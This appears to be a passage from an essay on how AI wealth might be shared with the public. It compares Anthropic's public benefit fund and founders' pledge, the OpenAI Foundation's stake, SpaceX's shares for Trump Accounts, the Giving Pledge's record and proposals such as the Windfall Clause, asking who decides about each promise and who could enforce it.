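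Anthropic sold its first public shares in November at $83 each. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* puts the fund's stake at nearly 850 million shares. By 4 December the price had risen about 45 per cent to roughly $120, which made the stake worth about $102 billion. That would pay $300 once to each of 340 million Americans, or about $12 to each of the 8.2 billion people on Earth. If the fund kept its shares and spent 3 per cent of their value a year, as Norway does with its oil fund, it could pay every American $9 a year.

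The best argument for the fund is that shares grow with the company. The board may also add another 2 per cent of Anthropic's shares each time the company's value rises by half. If these steps compound, a 100-fold rise would include 11 of them, since 1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130. The fund would then own

5% + (11 × 2%) = 27%.

The company was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, so after a 100-fold rise this stake would be worth around $40 trillion, or nearly $5,000 for each person alive today. But Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reports that the board does not have to add anything and that Anthropic has not said whether the stake has a ceiling. UA.News gives the first threshold as $124.50 a share, only a few dollars above the early December price, so the board may soon have to show whether it intends to add to the stake.

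The original 5 per cent needed stockholders' approval. Reports since the flotation conflict on whether the fund has its shares. UA.News says the fund has received them, while KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* describes a plan. If the vote is still to come, the founders can probably decide it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says a company formed by the seven founders has 50.1 per cent of the vote on matters put to stockholders generally. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) notes that this control has no expiry date, although if the founders cannot agree, their votes are cast in proportion to everyone else's.

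The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, is supposed to keep the company to its mission. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust elects four of the seven directors and that the founders have enough votes to elect the other three. The trustees choose their own successors. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Workers who have lost their jobs to AI have no say in choosing the trustees or directors, or in overruling the trust.

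She probably could not sue either. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' profits against the public good and the interests of people the company affects. But under Delaware law, directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and in a listed company they must hold 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A charity or a union could buy that many shares, but it would have to persuade a judge that the directors had failed to weigh the public good at all, which is hard when the law lets them decide how much weight to give it.

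Critics say Anthropic has not yet given anything away. Shares that a company issues to its own subsidiary remain under its control until the subsidiary sells them or hands them over. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor quoted by Boston 25 News, said the announcement reflected "more of an intention to do things in the future". The AI researcher Gary Marcus accused Anthropic of seeking public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure. A limited liability company doesn't have to spend at least 5 per cent of its assets a year, as an American private foundation does, and it can keep more of its activities secret.

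Defenders reply that this structure has practical advantages. A charity generally can't give money to people regardless of need, so it might be unable to pay a dividend to everyone who lost work to AI. Katherina Rosqueta, who studies philanthropy at the University of Pennsylvania, said such companies have much more freedom in how they use their resources. Anthropic also gave up some tax advantages, because it can claim a deduction only when shares reach a public charity. The announcement is only a few weeks old, and Anthropic has promised to publish the fund's rules.

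Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* quotes the political scientist Sarah Kreps, who thinks the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly. Until then the fund is untested, as the Highland chief's duty was in a good year.

### The founders' own shares

Anthropic's seven founders have separately promised to give away 80 per cent of their holdings. KSL values this at $112 billion at the offer price. At the early December price it was worth about $160 billion, nearly as much as all the foreign aid governments gave in 2025. Spread over twenty years, that would come to $8 billion a year, which could not replace the aid the United States has cut but could still save many lives.

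The promise is large even for very rich people, but keeping it would not make any of the founders poor. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 240 million shares for each founder after the company goes public. A founder who gave away four-fifths of them would still have shares worth nearly $6 billion.

Each founder decides where and when to give the money. Some are likely to help people outside the United States, because effective altruism, a movement that favours giving wherever it does the most good, has many supporters at the company. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing for a rise in donations. Peter Singer told the Associated Press that this was "a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. Other donors may prefer AI safety or animal welfare.

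A founder could probably go back on his pledge without breaking any law. American courts sometimes enforce a promise to a particular charity, especially if the charity has spent money because of it, but nobody can sue over a general promise to be charitable. The wording is also loose. Fortune (2026) describes a pledge of 80 per cent of the founders' wealth, while other reports mention only their equity. The difference may matter because each founder sold about $280 million of shares when the company went public.

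Employees' promises are firmer in some ways. Anthropic agreed to match their gifts of shares, three for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for newer staff, and reserved more than 550 million shares to do so. Many employees put shares in donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity. They cannot take these gifts back, but the money can stay in the accounts for years before anyone benefits. Most employees' shares cannot be sold until spring 2027, so the flotation has not yet shown how much they will give.

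### The OpenAI Foundation and the lost cap

OpenAI's promise began in 2019, when it created a profit-making arm and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. Somebody who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything more belonged to the non-profit that controlled the company.

OpenAI dropped the cap in October 2025, when it reorganised to make raising money easier. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 per cent stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold after fifteen years. It also kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

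To see what this exchange could cost the public, suppose the old caps had limited investors to a total of $1 trillion.

| Value of the company | Non-profit's part under the cap | Value of a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The stake is better for the non-profit if the company does moderately well, but the cap is much better if AI makes the company enormously rich. OpenAI therefore gave up most of the protection in the case it had designed the cap for. But investors might have refused to finance a company whose profits they could not fully share, and a cap on a failed company would have been worthless. Market Memo's *Breaking Down Anthropic's Ownership* says investors wanted a simpler structure before OpenAI sold shares to the public.

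The reorganisation also shows that outsiders can sometimes enforce a promise. In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the non-profit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, elected officials who supervise charities and could have gone to court. Charities and unions had campaigned for them to intervene. People who might one day benefit from the foundation's money could not have sued, but the officials and campaigners had enough leverage to save part of OpenAI's promise to them.

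The foundation must use its assets for charitable purposes, so nobody can legally return them to investors. Its own board chooses the recipients, who can live anywhere. In October 2025, the foundation and the company had nearly the same board members. According to Boston 25 News, the foundation committed $1 billion earlier in 2026, less than 1 per cent of what its stake was worth at the reorganisation.

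### Musk's shares for children

On 25 November SpaceX said that it would put one new share into every active Trump Account, an investment account for children that Congress created in 2025, and that Musk would add another from his own holdings. Roy (2026), in *One from the company and one from me personally*, reports that the company's share is due in December and Musk's after a restriction on his share sales ends in June 2027.

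International Business Times Australia's *Elon Musk Pledges SpaceX Shares To Every Active Trump Account* reports a share price of $127, so two shares are worth $254, or about $18 billion for 72 million children. Musk's half would cost him little. The Korea Times' *Musk says will give SpaceX share to 'every kid in America'* (2026) puts his stake at 38 per cent, or about 5.1 billion shares, so he would give away roughly 1.4 per cent of them. All SpaceX's stockholders would pay for the other half, because the new shares slightly reduce the value of each existing share.

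It is not yet clear how many children will benefit. The White House counts nearly 70 million accounts, but More notes in *SpaceX to give one share to every active Trump Account* that the government opened more than 60 million of them automatically. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's Free SpaceX Shares* (2026) points out that SpaceX has not said whether accounts that no parent has claimed count as "active". A child needs a Social Security number, though not usually citizenship. Adults get nothing, nor do children in other countries get a share unless they have that number.

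Analysts quoted in Quinn's *Musk Doubles SpaceX Share Offer to US Kids* see the gift as a way to win over the public and recruit future investors. The children gain whatever his motive. Once a share reaches an account, it belongs to the child, and Musk cannot take it back if he stops caring about public approval. Families cannot sell the share for five years or until the end of the year the child turns 17, whichever comes first.

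Musk told recipients to keep their shares because SpaceX might one day be worth a million times today's global economy. If he were right, and the company issued few new shares, two shares would be worth about $18 billion. An American teenager who had sold those two to pay for a car, or a child in Nairobi who never received any, would then depend on the generosity of people who still owned shares.

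| Pledge | Who decides | Who may benefit | Can the giver withdraw it? | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fund | Anthropic, until it publishes other rules | Charities or groups in any country | Probably, until money leaves the fund | Large enough stockholders |
| Founders' 80% | Each founder | Causes each founder chooses, in any country | Yes, until the shares change hands | Probably nobody |
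| OpenAI Foundation's stake | The foundation's board | Charitable causes in any country | Not for private gain | State attorneys general |
| SpaceX shares | SpaceX and Musk | Children with active Trump Accounts | Probably, until the shares reach an account | Probably nobody before then |

### Whether earlier donors kept their promises

Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge in 2010. Its signatories promise to give away at least half their wealth, during their lives or in their wills. More than 250 people and families have signed, including Elon Musk in 2012. The organisation describes the pledge as a moral commitment, not a legal contract.

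In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing American research group, examined the 57 American signatories of 2010. Thirty-two were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 166 per cent after inflation. The institute found only one living couple, John and Laura Arnold, who had given away enough to meet the pledge. Of 22 American signatories who had died, it judged that eight had met the pledge. About four-fifths of the original group's donations had gone to private foundations, which can take decades to spend the money.

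The Giving Pledge called the report misleading and said that the pledge had helped to create new norms of generosity. Living signatories can also point out that a promise to give in a will cannot be broken before death. Some of them gave away billions while their investments grew even faster. The record of those who died is harder to defend, although researchers can miss private gifts.

Rich people sometimes keep such promises. Andrew Carnegie gave away about nine-tenths of his fortune. Chuck Feeney, who made his money from duty-free shops, gave away almost everything and spent his old age in a rented flat. But neither Carnegie's doctrine nor the Giving Pledge gave anyone a way to make other rich people do the same.

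Donors can also keep giving but change their minds about whom to help. In 2015 Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan promised 99 per cent of their Facebook shares to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a limited liability company. The following year Chan helped to found a free school for poor families in East Palo Alto, California. In 2025 the school announced that it would close because the Initiative was ending its support, and the parents had no way to keep the school open. The Initiative promised $50 million to help the families and their communities, and it continued to spend heavily on medical research, which may help far more people.

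### Promises that others can enforce

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a more binding arrangement in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). An AI company would sign a contract to give away part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large. Companies might agree because the obligation seems remote and the promise improves their reputation today. In one illustrative version, a company pays nothing on profits below 0.1 per cent of the world's yearly output, 1 per cent on the part between 0.1 and 1 per cent of output, 20 per cent on the part between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on the part above 10 per cent.

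World output is about $120 trillion, so a company would owe nothing until its yearly profits passed $120 billion. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity" (2026). A company whose profits equalled 2 per cent of world output would owe about $250 billion a year, or $30 for each person on Earth, rising to about $8.2 trillion, or $1,000 each, at 20 per cent.

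Unlike Anthropic's fund, the clause would require larger payments as the company grew, without further approval from its board. It could also cover people in every country. But a company that earned a fifth of the world's income might be too powerful for any court to make it pay. It could move its profits to a subsidiary that had not signed, or offer beneficiaries a smaller sum now instead of years of litigation. The contract would be harder to evade if several rival companies signed it, because each would have a reason to stop the others from keeping money that it had to pay out.

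Taxes already do more than most of the pledges would. The United States taxes company profits at 21 per cent, which leaves $79 of every $100. Raising the rate to 25 per cent would take another $4, or about 5 per cent of what is left, much the same as giving the public 5 per cent of the company. Stockholders couldn't cancel the tax, and the government could spend the money without asking the founders. But Congress cut the rate from 35 to 21 per cent in 2017 and could cut it again. American taxes also do little for people in other countries, who might get more from a generous founder.

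Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a far larger transfer, in a bill that would give the public a 50 per cent stake in AI companies. At the early December price, half of Anthropic would have been worth about $1 trillion, or $3,000 for each American, ten times the company's own fund. Supporters can argue that the public should own much of a technology built partly from its writing and research. Opponents can argue that investors would put less money into companies if the government might take half of them, leaving Americans with a large share of something much smaller. Owners would probably also challenge such a law in court as an unlawful taking of property.

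A public stake would protect people only while they could influence the government that held it. If they lost that influence, the stake might make matters worse, because officials could live on AI profits as the rulers of a rentier state live on oil. OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI-driven growth and could pay the returns directly to people. This proposal has the same weakness if politicians can change the payments, as they did in Alaska.

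Giving each citizen shares would make it harder for a government to keep the money, but she might still have to sell them. In 1992, Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies, but prices were rising so fast that many people sold theirs for very little, and a few buyers gained control of valuable firms. Governments could ban sales and let each share expire when its owner died, so that nobody could buy up other people's income.

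Small stockholders have one useful protection. The founders cannot pay themselves a dividend without paying other stockholders at the same rate, because all of Anthropic's ordinary shares carry the same claim on profits. Zinner reports that Amazon holds 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 per cent, in shares that have the same claim on profits but no general vote. If the founders tried to cheat stockholders as a group, Amazon and Google would have both the motive and the legal resources to resist. They would be much less helpful to small stockholders if the founders bought the two companies off separately, or if Anthropic stopped paying dividends and reinvested everything.

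All these designs rely on courts, which need somebody to carry out their orders. If one company or government controlled an automated army, a citizen's share certificate would be worth only what the controller chose to honour. Her claim would be safer if several owners or states remained strong enough to restrain one another and some of them held the same kind of claim.

Foreign governments could help by owning shares in AI companies. Norway's oil fund already owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, and if a company mistreats it, it can sue, sell its shares or ask Norway's government to retaliate. Poorer countries could buy shares too, or ask the founders to give some to funds those countries control. The founders could not take the shares back if they later changed their minds, but the people the money was meant for would have to trust their own government.
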